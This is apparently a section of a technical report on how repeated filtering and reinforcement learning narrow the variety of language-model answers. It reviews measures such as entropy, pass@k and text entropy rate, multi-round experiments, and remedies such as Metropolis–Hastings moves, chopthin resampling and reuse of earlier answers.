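Variety among correct answers was also useful in practice. Two of the models answered about 49 per cent of MATH algebra questions correctly on the first attempt, but one had twice the embedding distance among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the more varied model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7. This is evidence that embedding distance measures something useful, though it comes from only two models.

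### Whether entropy gives a reliable warning

Yu and colleagues tested whether token entropy indicates how well a model reasons. They trained three- and seven-billion-parameter models using six reinforcement-learning objectives, with the same data and settings for each model size. The objectives ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy, and the most accurate objective changed with model size and benchmark. At the smaller size, the Clip-Cov objective finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy. Another objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training but still reached 61 per cent on MATH problems, up from 48.6 before training.

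Part of the explanation is that wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones in all 12 trained models, even among answers to the same question, though the difference was within the margin of error in two of them. Entropy will therefore tend to fall when a model improves by making fewer mistakes.

Entropy was a somewhat better guide to variety than to accuracy. GTPO, whose entropy was near zero, kept the fewest strategies of any objective at both model sizes, 84 and 86 per cent of the original effective number. It also had the lowest pass@64. But Clip-Cov kept 96 per cent at the smaller size despite its low entropy. Across objectives, the share of strategies kept had a rank correlation with pass@64 of 0.81 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger. These correlations are based on only six and five models, respectively, each trained once.

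Entropy is still worth logging. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few processors, recommends recording it from the first step. In the first version of a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Sampled answers to the same question became alike and received similar rewards, so the model had nothing left to learn from. The run did not crash and the reward could still look normal, so a developer who watched only the reward could have kept paying for a run that had stopped improving.

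The two findings are compatible because Yu and colleagues compare entropy between training objectives, whereas Verma follows it within one run. Verma also warns against comparing values between tasks, because one family of runs sustained entropies above 3 and another did well at about 0.8. A single failed run does not show how often entropy falls harmlessly, however, and GTPO's accuracy shows that a model can keep much of its ability after a steep fall. A sudden drop is best treated as a reason to count strategies, and a stable value is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

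Changes in behaviour may give an earlier warning than the reward. In later versions of the same agent, Verma found that the number of searches per question rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. The suggested alarm level, 1.5 times the usual number, is a rule of thumb from those runs. A loop without tools could track the mix of solution strategies instead.

### Text entropy rate

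When token probabilities are unavailable, a developer can estimate entropy from the text alone. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, uses an estimator by Kontoyiannis and colleagues from 1998. At each word i, it finds the length Λᵢ of the shortest run of words starting there that has not appeared earlier in the text. For n words, the entropy rate in bits per word is

n · log₂ n / (Λ₁ + … + Λₙ).

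In "multiply the wage, multiply the hours", the lengths are 1, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1, because the second "multiply the" repeats the first. The rate is 6 · 2.58/9, or 1.72 bits, compared with 2.58 for six different words (calculated here). The estimate is unreliable for short texts, so Mitchell uses the first 1,500 words and discards shorter texts. This excludes most answers to mathematics problems. Computing the estimate takes less than 10 milliseconds per document.

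Mitchell tested the measure in two kinds of repeated generation without a verifier. In the first, a model repeatedly rephrased the same texts. The average text entropy rate fell at the same pace as token entropy, but within a generation the two measures ranked the documents almost independently. The text entropy rate could therefore track the overall decline without identifying which documents had lost the most.

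In the second experiment, Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its own long articles for six generations. The two measures agreed better here. Their rank correlation within topics averaged 0.45 and was positive for 30 of 39 topics. This kind of collapse mainly made the articles repeat phrases, which the estimator measures directly. Token entropy was also a poor basis for comparison, because its standard deviation across documents fell from 2.17 to 0.13 after one generation, leaving little variation to distinguish them.

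Choosing training articles by text entropy rate led to 42 per cent more distinct three-word sequences after six generations than choosing at random. But the two methods did not differ in a comparison based on embeddings, and accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell equally with both. Text entropy rate also doesn't measure similarity between answers, so sixteen copies of one well-written essay would all score highly. Mitchell suggested a related cross-entropy rate that would compare new documents with those of earlier generations, but did not test it.

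### Costs and uses

The costs in this table are additional to those of sampling and checking answers in the loop itself.

| Measure | Extra cost | Access needed | Loss it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Almost none | Full token probabilities | Less variety in wording, in right and wrong answers alike |
| Whole-answer entropy | Almost none | Probabilities of the sampled tokens | The same over whole answers, or among correct answers only with the correction above |
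| Warning index from gradients | Low | Full token probabilities | Answers that training pushes in the same direction |
| Pass@k | High for large k | Samples and a verifier | Prompts the model no longer solves |
| Pass-rate histogram | None | Samples and a verifier | Prompts that always or never succeed |
| Distinct correct strategies | Low with equations, high with a judge | Samples, a verifier and labels | Missing or rare strategies |
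| Embedding distance, Vendi score | Low | Samples and an embedding model | Narrower meaning or style, depending on the embedding |
| Lexical diversity | Almost none | Samples | Repeated wording across answers |
| Text entropy rate | Under 10 milliseconds per document | Texts of at least 1,500 words | Repetition within a long answer |

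## What experiments on repeated filtering have found

Four studies show what happens to these measures when a loop runs for several rounds. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) tracked the variety of answers as accuracy rose. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined loops in which a model judges its own answers. *B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran nine rounds, first with fixed settings and then with settings that adjusted automatically. Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared filtered training with reinforcement learning that also uses rejected answers. The models in the 2024 studies are now old, so their accuracies matter less here than the changes from round to round.

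| Study | Models | Training problems | Rounds | Answers per prompt | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B | General knowledge, mathematics, programming | About 5 | 50 | Correct labels |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen-1.5, 7 to 72 billion parameters | Mathematics | A few | 128 | Mostly the model itself |
| Zeng and colleagues | Mainly Mistral-7B | Mainly mathematics | 9 | 32 or 64 | Correct labels, with or without a reward model |
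| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LLaMA-3.2-3B | Mathematics | Over 100 short ones | 4 | Correct labels |

### Rising accuracy, falling variety

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on human solutions. In every later round, they sampled 50 answers per training problem at a temperature of 0.75 and trained the latest model on the correct ones. On GSM8K, this raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 41.6 to 53.9 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 61.8 to 68.9, but LLaMA-3-8B's rose only from 66.4 to 69.1. Accuracy levelled off or fell after four or five rounds. Wu and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and a version that alternated between DPO and filtered fine-tuning.

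For Mistral-7B, they also measured the variety of 50 sampled answers per problem after every round, separately for right and wrong answers. The measures were the share of distinct n-grams, the average embedding distance and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. All three fell with all three training methods, for both right and wrong answers.

Part of the fall in diversity among correct answers may arise because two of these measures depend on how many answers are counted. Both measure the share of distinct items, which tends to shrink as the number of items grows, and a loop that raises accuracy produces more correct answers. If a model produces five solutions equally often, each with its own equation, the share averages 74 per cent among 4 correct answers but only 30 per cent among 16 (calculated here), even though the five solutions remain equally common.

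The other results suggest that the narrowing was still real. Average embedding distance does not depend on the number of answers in this way. Wrong answers became rarer as accuracy rose. If the count were the only influence, their shares of distinct n-grams and equations should have risen, but they fell.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to solve new problems through the loop. They selected test problems that a later model solved with its single most likely answer but the first fine-tuned model did not. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of them. The loop had mostly made existing solutions more likely, which is all that an ideal loop can do. This test is uninformative for the general-knowledge questions, though, because each has five options and 64 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

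Results on unfamiliar problems were mixed. After training on GSM8K, Mistral-7B became less accurate on the algebra problems in MATH with filtered fine-tuning and with the alternating method. DPO raised its overall accuracy but widened the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest problems. LLaMA-2-70B, trained with the alternating method for five rounds, improved on MATH even though its answers to GSM8K became less varied, so less variety does not always mean worse performance on new problems. Model size may explain the difference between the two models, but the 70-billion-parameter run also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

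### Why the gains stop when a model checks itself

Song and colleagues measured how much filtering could still improve accuracy in each round. Their measure, the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all sampled answers. When the gap is zero, filtering does not improve accuracy, however many answers the verifier rejects.

Before the loop, 53.2 per cent of Qwen-1.5-7B's answers to GSM8K were correct. When the model explained its judgement before accepting or rejecting an answer, the gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and all its answers was 4.1 percentage points. Averaged over questions, about 43 per cent of the accepted answers were therefore wrong (calculated here). The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and four on MATH, at a similar pace for all model sizes. When the model gave a one-word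 verdict instead, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

In the first round, the accuracy of the two smallest models rose by more than the gap. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to formatting. Fine-tuning had taught the models to present their final answers in the form the test required. A developer who tracks only accuracy could mistake this gain for better reasoning.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose over the rounds when k was small and fell when k was large. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones. An invented example shows how this can happen even in an ideal loop:

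| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Chance that the verifier accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 60% |
| One tempting mistake | 50% | 80% |
| Other mistakes | 45% | 20% |

In the first round, the share of correct answers rises to 5.8 per cent because selection removes most of the other mistakes. It then falls to 5.1 per cent in the second round and 4.0 in the third as the tempting mistake displaces correct answers. Pass@32 for this question drops from 81 per cent to 73 after three rounds and to 16 after ten. Average accuracy over many questions could still rise, because the verifier may score the easier ones correctly. These figures are this report's own calculations.

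The effective sample size (ESS) would give no warning in this example, because the ESS fraction is the acceptance rate, which rises from 52 per cent towards 80. The generation-verification gap reveals the problem by turning negative in the second round. Estimating the gap requires correct labels, but a small labelled set of problems is enough.

### Nine rounds with an answer key

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human solutions to MATH problems, then ran nine rounds of 500 training steps. In each round they sampled 32 answers per problem at temperature 1.0. Training continued from the last checkpoint and kept the optimiser's state, so the rounds resembled one continuous run.

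They monitored what they call exploration and exploitation. Exploration is the model's ability to produce varied correct answers. Besides pass@k, they measured it by the share of distinct equations among correct answers and by pass@K-S, which requires at least S different correct answers among K samples. Exploitation is the reward's ability to pick out correct answers. They measured it by Reward@K-S, the share of problems for which the S highest-ranked of K answers are all correct.

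When an answer key was the only verifier, accuracy rose more and more slowly and the share of distinct equations dropped sharply. Pass@K-S rose and then declined, and pass@32 ended close to the level of a model trained only on human solutions. Reward@K-S kept improving on MATH.

Adding a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, stopped the fall in distinct equations. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the reward model preserves variety by favouring good reasoning. Their formula suggests that accepting wrong answers may also explain the result. It adds 1 for a correct final answer to the score of the weakest step, which is between −1 and 1, and accepts any total above 0. Nearly every correct answer passes, but so does a wrong answer whose weakest step has a positive score. At that threshold, the reward model seems to add wrong answers to the training set more than it removes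 correct answers with poor reasoning. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and their experiments do not test it.

To adjust the loop automatically, they combined the quantity and quality of the selected answers into a balance score. If a loop selects m answers to a problem and u of them are unique and correct, the score is

min(u/n\*, 1) · u/m,

where n\* is the desired number of correct answers per problem. In their mathematics runs n\* was 6, because they wanted 67,500 training answers for 11,500 problems. Two selected answers that are both correct score only 0.33, because there are too few of them. Eight selected answers of which six are unique and correct score 0.75, and 64 of which 16 are unique and correct score 0.25.

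Before each round, B-STaR tests a range of temperatures and reward thresholds on 600 training problems and adopts the pair with the highest average score. The selected temperature was 0.5 in the first round and mostly between 0.9 and 1.1 from the third round onward. The threshold fell from 0 to −0.1. With 64 answers per problem, B-STaR reached 27.8 per cent accuracy on MATH and a pass@32 of 67.2, compared with 23.2 and 62.6 for the same loop with fixed settings. The gradual change mattered, because a loop that used a temperature of 1.1 and a threshold of −0.1 from the start reached only 18.2 per cent accuracy.

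The advantage was smaller for a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 29.2 per cent on MATH with B-STaR and 27.8 with fixed settings. The balance score is also an incomplete measure of variety. It stops rewarding additional correct answers after the sixth, and six rewordings of one method could score as high as six different methods.

### Does a correct verifier prevent the loss?

Studies seem to disagree on whether filtering with correct labels prevents a loss of variety. Song and colleagues repeated their loop for Qwen-1.5-7B on GSM8K with correct labels in place of the model's own judgement, and pass@k no longer fell. When they used Qwen-1.5-72B, a stronger verifier that still makes mistakes, pass@k fell again. They conclude that variety declines because the model concentrates on wrong answers that the verifier accepts. But Wu and colleagues also filtered with correct labels, as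 did Zeng and colleagues, and both groups report a loss of variety.

| | Song and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen-1.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
| Evaluation | GSM8K | 500 problems from MATH |
| Rounds | A few | 9 |
| Measure | Pass@k | Distinct equations among correct answers, and pass@K-S |
| Result with correct labels | No fall | Distinct equations fell sharply, pass@K-S rose and then fell |

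Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since pass@k cannot detect a loss of variety among correct solutions. Song and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that correct labels kept problems solvable, but it does not show how many different solutions to each problem the model could still produce.

The number of rounds and the difficulty of the problems may matter too. Zeng and colleagues saw pass@K-S improve before it declined, so a shorter run could have missed the decline. More than half of Qwen's answers to GSM8K were correct at the start, whereas Mistral-7B, after training on human solutions, solved only 17 per cent of the MATH problems on the first attempt. A harder test contains more problems that the model rarely solves, and these are the ones it is most likely to stop solving.

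Even so, the evidence that pass@k falls in a loop with correct labels is weak. Zeng and colleagues compared three such loops with training on human solutions alone. The table gives pass@32 percentages for Mistral-7B on mathematics and Llama-3-8B on APPS, a set of programming problems.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 60.8 | 88.5 | 43.5 |
| Loop that restarts from the original model | 60.0 | 89.9 | 43.9 |
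| Loop that continues from the last checkpoint | 63.4 | 88.9 | 44.3 |
| The same, keeping the optimiser's state | 57.2 | 88.1 | 45.8 |

Six of the nine loop results are higher than the baseline. The largest fall is 3.6 percentage points, which is only about 1.2 standard errors on 500 test problems if the two scores are independent (calculated here).

The loss of distinct equations is also less certain than it looks, because Zeng and colleagues use the same measure as Wu and colleagues, a share that falls as correct answers become more common. After training on human solutions alone, 31.2 per cent of MATH problems had at least four different correct answers among 32. In the three loops, the figure was between 33.6 and 38.2 per cent. The models therefore produced more correct answers that differed in some way, even though a smaller share of their equations was distinct.

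The best evidence that correct answers become less varied is therefore the fall in embedding distance that Wu and colleagues found in one model, Mistral-7B. The results suggest that a correct verifier removes one cause of collapse, the spread of accepted mistakes, but does not guarantee that the model will keep producing different correct solutions. Since an ideal loop would preserve the relative frequencies of correct solutions, the remaining loss must come from finite samples or from training.

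Checking only the final answer also lets through solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so a loop can still spread bad methods without any fall in measured accuracy.

### Training only on accepted answers

Xiong and colleagues tested whether rejected answers are useful for training. They trained on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems, and in each round sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts. RAFT trained only on the correct answers, whereas GRPO also lowered the probability of wrong ones. RAFT++ also trained only on correct answers, but it used importance weights and limited how much any one token could affect an update. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

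| Model | Before training | RAFT | RAFT++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.1% | 25.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |

RAFT's final accuracy on Qwen was 4 percentage points below GRPO's, but RAFT++ closed nearly all of that gap without using any wrong answers. Most of RAFT's disadvantage therefore came from how it reused each batch for several updates. The lack of negative examples accounts for at most a small part of the gap on Qwen, and about a third of the gap on LLaMA.

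The fast loss of entropy appeared in a comparison between RAFT++ and GRPO, so it does not directly explain why plain RAFT did worse. RAFT++ improved more slowly from about round 100, once its entropy had settled at a low level. On LLaMA, Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on how much an update could increase a token's probability. This kept entropy steadier and improved rewards late in training, although the model still learned only from correct answers. Discarding incorrect answers therefore does not inevitably cause entropy to fall rapidly.

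This experiment shows how entropy and accuracy changed, but not whether the model lost solution strategies.

### Overtraining on solved problems

More recent explanations of the loss of diversity come from work on online reinforcement learning, which updates the model continually on fresh answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check against an answer key.

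In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight answers per problem, for 20 passes through the set. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Over the whole run, the share of training problems with at least seven of eight answers correct rose from 16 to 64 per cent.

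Chen and colleagues start from the formula for pass@k. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. This factor is large when p is close to zero and tiny otherwise. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. So if one of eight sampled answers is correct, more training on the problem will probably hardly improve pass@256, though it can still make the model's answers more alike. Chen and colleagues call such training overtraining.

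To test this, they trained separate models, each only on problems with a given number of correct answers out of eight. Training on problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct answers tended to lower it, and the declines grew with the number of correct answers. In another comparison, which used a method that gives more weight to wrong answers, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9 to 79.4 per cent but lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

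The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. But it failed all 256 attempts on a larger number of problems that it had previously solved, so the gains did not show in the overall pass@256. A developer can see both changes by recording which problems enter and leave the solved set, not just the total.

The explanation applies only partly to filtered fine-tuning. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the reinforcement-learning update only makes those answers less likely. A filtering loop skips such a problem because it has no accepted answer to train on. It therefore lacks the only kind of update that raised pass@256 in the experiment, and Chen and colleagues would regard every problem it does train on as nearly solved for this purpose.

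That does not mean each of its updates does harm. In an ideal loop, more training on a solved problem raises its pass rate and leaves the balance between its correct solutions unchanged. An update does harm only if the training is imperfect or affects other problems. The two benchmarks on which Chen and colleagues found the clearest losses were not part of the training set, so those losses must have come from training on other problems. No experiment discussed here has tested whether filtered fine-tuning causes losses in the same way.

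Entropy can also fall without repeated passes through the same problems. By round 100, Xiong and colleagues had used about 102,000 prompts, or 12 per cent of their collection if none repeated (calculated here), and the entropy of RAFT++ was already low. Training on problems that the model could already solve might instead explain that fall.

### Which correct answers gain most

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) identify two causes of the collapse. The first is selection bias, in which the model samples its common correct answers more often, so they are more likely to be rewarded. The second is reinforcement bias, in which common correct answers gain more probability from the same reward than rare ones do.

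Suppose a model gives one correct solution with probability 0.4, another with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. In four samples, the common solution has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and the rare one 34 per cent (calculated here). In the theory of Gai and colleagues, a correct solution that does not appear earns no reward, so on average the common solution becomes more probable relative to the rare one.

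By itself, the second driver, reinforcement bias, removes wrong answers without narrowing the choice among correct ones. Their proof assumes that every correct solution receives its reward, and shows that each then gains in proportion to its starting probability. If two correct solutions start at 0.4 and 0.1 and training removes all wrong answers, they rise to 0.8 and 0.2, so the first is still four times as likely as the second. The ideal loop has exactly the same effect.

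Selection bias also changes when a loop fine-tunes on every accepted answer. The rare solution is often missing from the training set, but when it appears among only a few correct answers, it makes up a larger share than usual. These effects cancel, so as long as at least one answer to the problem is accepted, the rare solution's expected share of the accepted answers remains 20 per cent. The consistent bias in the reinforcement-learning theory therefore becomes random drift in this kind of loop. Both comparisons are this report's own derivations, and no experiment discussed here has tested them on a filtering loop.

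In one comparison by Gai and colleagues, GRPO was 9.5 percentage points better than the original model at k = 1 and 0.7 points better at k = 2,048, but 3.8 points worse at k = 8,192. For the GRPO model that Chen and colleagues tested on MATH-500, the advantage had disappeared by k = 8. A stable pass@32 therefore does not rule out losses at higher k, and the point where they appear varies widely between models and tasks.

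Differential smoothing adds a bonus for unlikely correct answers and an extra penalty for unlikely wrong ones. In the same comparison with the original model, it improved pass@k at every tested value of k, including by 12.7 points at k = 1 and 1.6 points at k = 8,192. One method can therefore improve both accuracy and coverage, at least in online reinforcement learning.

Gai and colleagues also found that rewarding entropy helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A general entropy bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4 per cent on Countdown puzzles, which had an average of 15.7 unique correct solutions each, but lowered it by 6 per cent on mathematics problems with an average of 3.7. A fall in entropy is probably a more serious warning for tasks with many valid solutions.

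### Larger models and open-ended tasks

The pattern also appears in large models. The generation-verification gap closed about as quickly for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as for the smallest one, and LLaMA-2-70B's answers became less varied over five rounds. But Song and colleagues tracked pass@k through the loop only for a 7-billion-parameter model, so they did not test whether a larger model would keep more of its rare solutions.

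Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with a definite right answer. A loop that trains an assistant with a reward model can favour a style or tone even when several answers are equally useful. The closest evidence in this report for such loops is Dong and colleagues' comparison of word variety, which showed that temperature and sample size could change the outcome. Word counts can miss a loss of meaning, as Karouzos and colleagues found with stories. A multi-round experiment on open-ended answers would need to measure both word variety and meaning.

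### Effective sample size and ancestry in these experiments

None of the four multi-round studies reports an effective sample size (ESS) for each round or tracks labelled strategies from the first round to the last, so their results cannot show how much of the narrowing was due to drift.

Data from Wu and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much variety drift alone would remove. After the initial fine-tuning, 62.7 per cent of Mistral-7B's sampled answers to the GSM8K test problems were correct, but only 14.3 per cent of those to MATH. If the model were about as accurate on the training problems, 50 samples would give an average ESS of about 31 on GSM8K and 7 on MATH. If every problem had that many accepted answers, drift alone would remove about 12 per cent of the variety on GSM8K over four rounds, and about 45 per cent on MATH (ESS values and losses calculated here).

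These estimates ignore differences between problems and changes in accuracy during the loop, but they suggest a way to test for drift without repeating the loop. If drift is the main cause, variety among correct answers should fall much faster on problems with few accepted answers. If it falls just as fast on problems with dozens, the training method or sampling temperature is a more likely cause.

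## Restoring variety: rejuvenation moves and their substitutes

If drift has removed solutions that the verifier scored as highly as the survivors, a developer may want to restore them without undoing the selection. Statisticians face a similar problem with particle filters, which hold many copies of a few particles after each resampling step. In 2001, Walter Gilks and Carlo Berzuini proposed the resample-move algorithm, which randomly changes each particle after selection using a rule that leaves the target distribution unchanged. These changes are called rejuvenation moves.

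The rule is one step of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, such as repeatedly shuffling a pack of cards. Another shuffle changes the order of a well-shuffled pack but leaves it just as random. Similarly, a particle that follows the target distribution before the move still follows it afterwards, so its weight needs no correction. Identical copies separate because they take different random steps.

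In 2006 Pierre Del Moral, Arnaud Doucet and Ajay Jasra built such moves into a general method, the SMC sampler, in which every particle is a complete candidate. When the move at step t leaves the target γₜ unchanged, a particle's weight is γₜ(y)/γₜ₋₁(y), evaluated before the move. The ideal loop's targets are proportional to r(x, y)ᵗ · p₀(y | x), so this ratio is the reward r(x, y). By this report's own derivation, then, the loop computes the right weights, but it has no such move. It retrains the model on a finite set of answers and samples again, which is not guaranteed to leave the target unchanged.

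### One move on a text

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, show how to make such a move with a language model. Their method, QAlign, does no training. It samples answers from a distribution proportional to p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), the same form as the solution to RLHF. Each step is a Metropolis–Hastings step, which proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it:

1. Pick a random position in the current answer y, with every token equally likely.
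2. Keep the text before that position and let the model write a new ending, which gives a new answer y′.
3. Score y′ and accept it with probability min{1, exp[(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))/β] · |y|/|y′|}, where |y| is the length of y in tokens. Otherwise keep y.

In general, the acceptance probability is the target ratio (the new answer's target probability over the old one's) times the proposal ratio (the probability of proposing the reverse change over that of proposing this one). Both answers share a beginning, so the language model's part of the target ratio is p(new ending)/p(old ending). The proposal ratio contains the inverse of this fraction, so the two cancel. Only the rewards and the lengths remain, the lengths because a longer answer has more positions to pick from. The step needs no token probabilities, so it could work on a closed model.

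Suppose the current answer has 60 tokens and a reward of 2, the new one has 50 tokens and a reward of 1.5, and β = 1. The step accepts the worse answer with probability exp(−0.5) · 60/50, or 73 per cent (calculated here), whereas best-of-n would always reject it. If the verifier only marks answers right or wrong, and the chain starts from a correct answer, the step rejects every wrong answer and accepts a correct one with probability min(1, |y|/|y′|).

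Faria and Smith used 128 GSM8K training problems to choose a β at which the chain accepted about half of its proposals. With 1,024 sampled answers per question, the open model Tülu 3 8B averaged 67.1 per cent accuracy on five benchmarks using QAlign, compared with 62.3 per cent using majority voting and 53.5 per cent using best-of-n. In another test on GSM8K, best-of-n overtook QAlign for a while, then got worse as its budget grew, while QAlign kept improving. Sampling from a fixed target is thus practical for text and can be safer than maximising an imperfect reward.

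These experiments do not show that rejuvenation moves would restore variety in a loop. Successive answers share a beginning, and Faria and Smith acknowledge that this slows exploration. If a solution to the babysitting problem commits to its strategy in the first tenth of its text, only about one step in ten can change that strategy, and the rest only reword what follows. The steps for one answer must also run one after another, each with its own call to the verifier.

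The choice of which model writes the new endings matters even more. If the latest model writes them, the move preserves that model's reweighted distribution, including the gaps left by earlier rounds. To recover a strategy that the latest model has lost, the reference model must write the new endings. But with a right-or-wrong verifier, the developer could instead sample fresh answers from the reference model and keep the correct ones, which targets the same distribution without running a chain. Moves are more attractive on hard prompts, where fresh answers rarely pass but the opening of a correct answer may make another correct ending likely.

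*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* cites a 2026 decoder by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues that applies Metropolis–Hastings moves after resampling. No study discussed here has used these moves between training rounds.

### Discarding fewer answers

A gentler selection rule leaves less to repair. Ordinary resampling gives all survivors equal weight, so it must delete many light particles and copy heavy ones. The chopthin rule, which Gandy and Lau published in 2016, only limits the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, to a bound η. It computes a threshold a from the weights and treats each particle as follows:

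- A particle with a weight w below a survives with probability w/a and then has weight a.
- A particle with a weight between a and ηa/2 stays as it is.
- A heavier particle splits into equal pieces, 2w/(ηa) of them on average.

The threshold is set so that the expected number of particles stays at N. The eight answers from the section on effective sample size have weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and five of 0.04. With η = 5.83, the setting in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, their threshold is 0.063. Each of the five light answers then has a 64 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 32 per cent under systematic resampling, a common rule that spaces its draws evenly (calculated here). Because the survivors carry their unequal weights forward, the target stays the same on average.

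In one test with 32 particles on MATH problems, chopthin left an average of 15.2 distinct solutions, compared with 13.0 for systematic resampling. Across three models and five benchmarks, chopthin raised the share of problems with at least one correct particle in 13 of 15 settings. But accuracy hardly changed, and sometimes fell, when the decoder picked its final answer in proportion to weight, a rule that ignores variety. Accuracy improved more consistently when the decoder chose the answer with the largest number of distinct solutions.

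For a loop with graded rewards, the equivalent would be to train on many answers with unequal weights instead of on the single best one, though this is untested. With a right-or-wrong verifier it adds nothing, since keeping every accepted answer already preserves all the variety in the batch. A gentler selection rule also can't bring back a solution that is absent from the batch.

### Two tests for a remedy

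Developers mostly use cruder remedies than these. It helps to ask whether each one leaves the target unchanged, meaning the distribution that an ideal loop would reach, and whether it can bring back a lost mode. For a language model, a mode is a group of similar answers, such as those that use the same solution strategy. The verdicts in the table are this report's own judgements, and the reasons follow.

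| Remedy | Target unchanged? | Can it bring back a lost mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings moves | Yes | Only if the model that writes the endings still produces it |
| Higher temperature | No | Only if the model still gives it some probability |
| Fresh prompts | Yes | No |
| Answers from earlier rounds | Yes with a right-or-wrong verifier, otherwise no | If an earlier round stored it |
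| Unfiltered reference data | No | Yes, along with the reference model's mistakes |
| Averaging weights with an early checkpoint | No | Often |
| Different training divergence | Yes, for some methods | Slowly, if it still turns up in samples |
| Rollback | No | Yes, but it gives up later gains |

### Temperature and fresh prompts

Raising the temperature flattens the distribution. Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.96 and four others 0.01 each. If a temperature of 1.5 were applied to whole answers, it would raise each rare solution to 0.04 (calculated here). A solution with almost no probability would still almost never be sampled, and mistakes would also become more likely.

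In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, the temperature that produced the highest top reward among 10 to 100 samples after RLHF was between 1.2 and 1.3. The report recommends readjusting the temperature as the loop proceeds, and B-STaR automates such an adjustment.

Even a well-tuned temperature has limits. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of sampling from small fine-tuned models on GSM8K. Three common token-level methods, each at its best setting, gave a pass@4 of about 67 per cent. Submitting the four final answers with the highest total probability under the model would have given 83 per cent, so token-level sampling missed correct answers that the model already ranked among its top four. In a loop, the verifier discards most of the extra mistakes that a higher temperature produces, so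 raising it mainly adds computing time, unless the verifier accepts some of those mistakes.

With fresh prompts, each prompt goes through selection only once, so drift on that prompt cannot build up over many rounds, and the target for every prompt stays the same. But new prompts do not restore lost solutions to old ones, and training on them can still narrow the model in general, as the early fall in RAFT++'s entropy suggests.

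### Answers from earlier rounds

*Llama 2* describes the best-known case of a loop that went wrong and recovered. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model with human feedback, using only rejection sampling for the first three. In each round, the developers sampled several answers to every prompt from the most recent 70-billion-parameter model, used a reward model to choose the best, and fine-tuned on those. Up to the third version, they chose only among samples from the version just before. The models improved overall but lost some abilities. For example, the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems.

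From then on, the developers also included top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds. *Llama 2* reports considerable improvements and says this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. The developers noticed the regression by reading outputs, and the report describes no comparison in which only the data changed. The case also concerns forgetting a skill rather than giving less varied answers to one prompt. It is still valuable evidence because it comes from a real assistant and a reward model, whereas most experiments on loops use mathematics and an answer key.

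Restarting every round from the reference model may not be enough to prevent regression. *Llama 2* says that each new version started from the base model. If that includes the third version, it regressed despite the restart, and changing the data fixed the problem.

Reusing old answers can restore variety only if they are selected for training. Under best-of-n, an old answer is selected when it outscores the new ones, so the reward model must give lower scores to new answers that are worse. If old and new answers use different strategies but score alike, reuse restores variety only by chance. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes another safeguard. Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round but sometimes from the checkpoint best at a particular skill.

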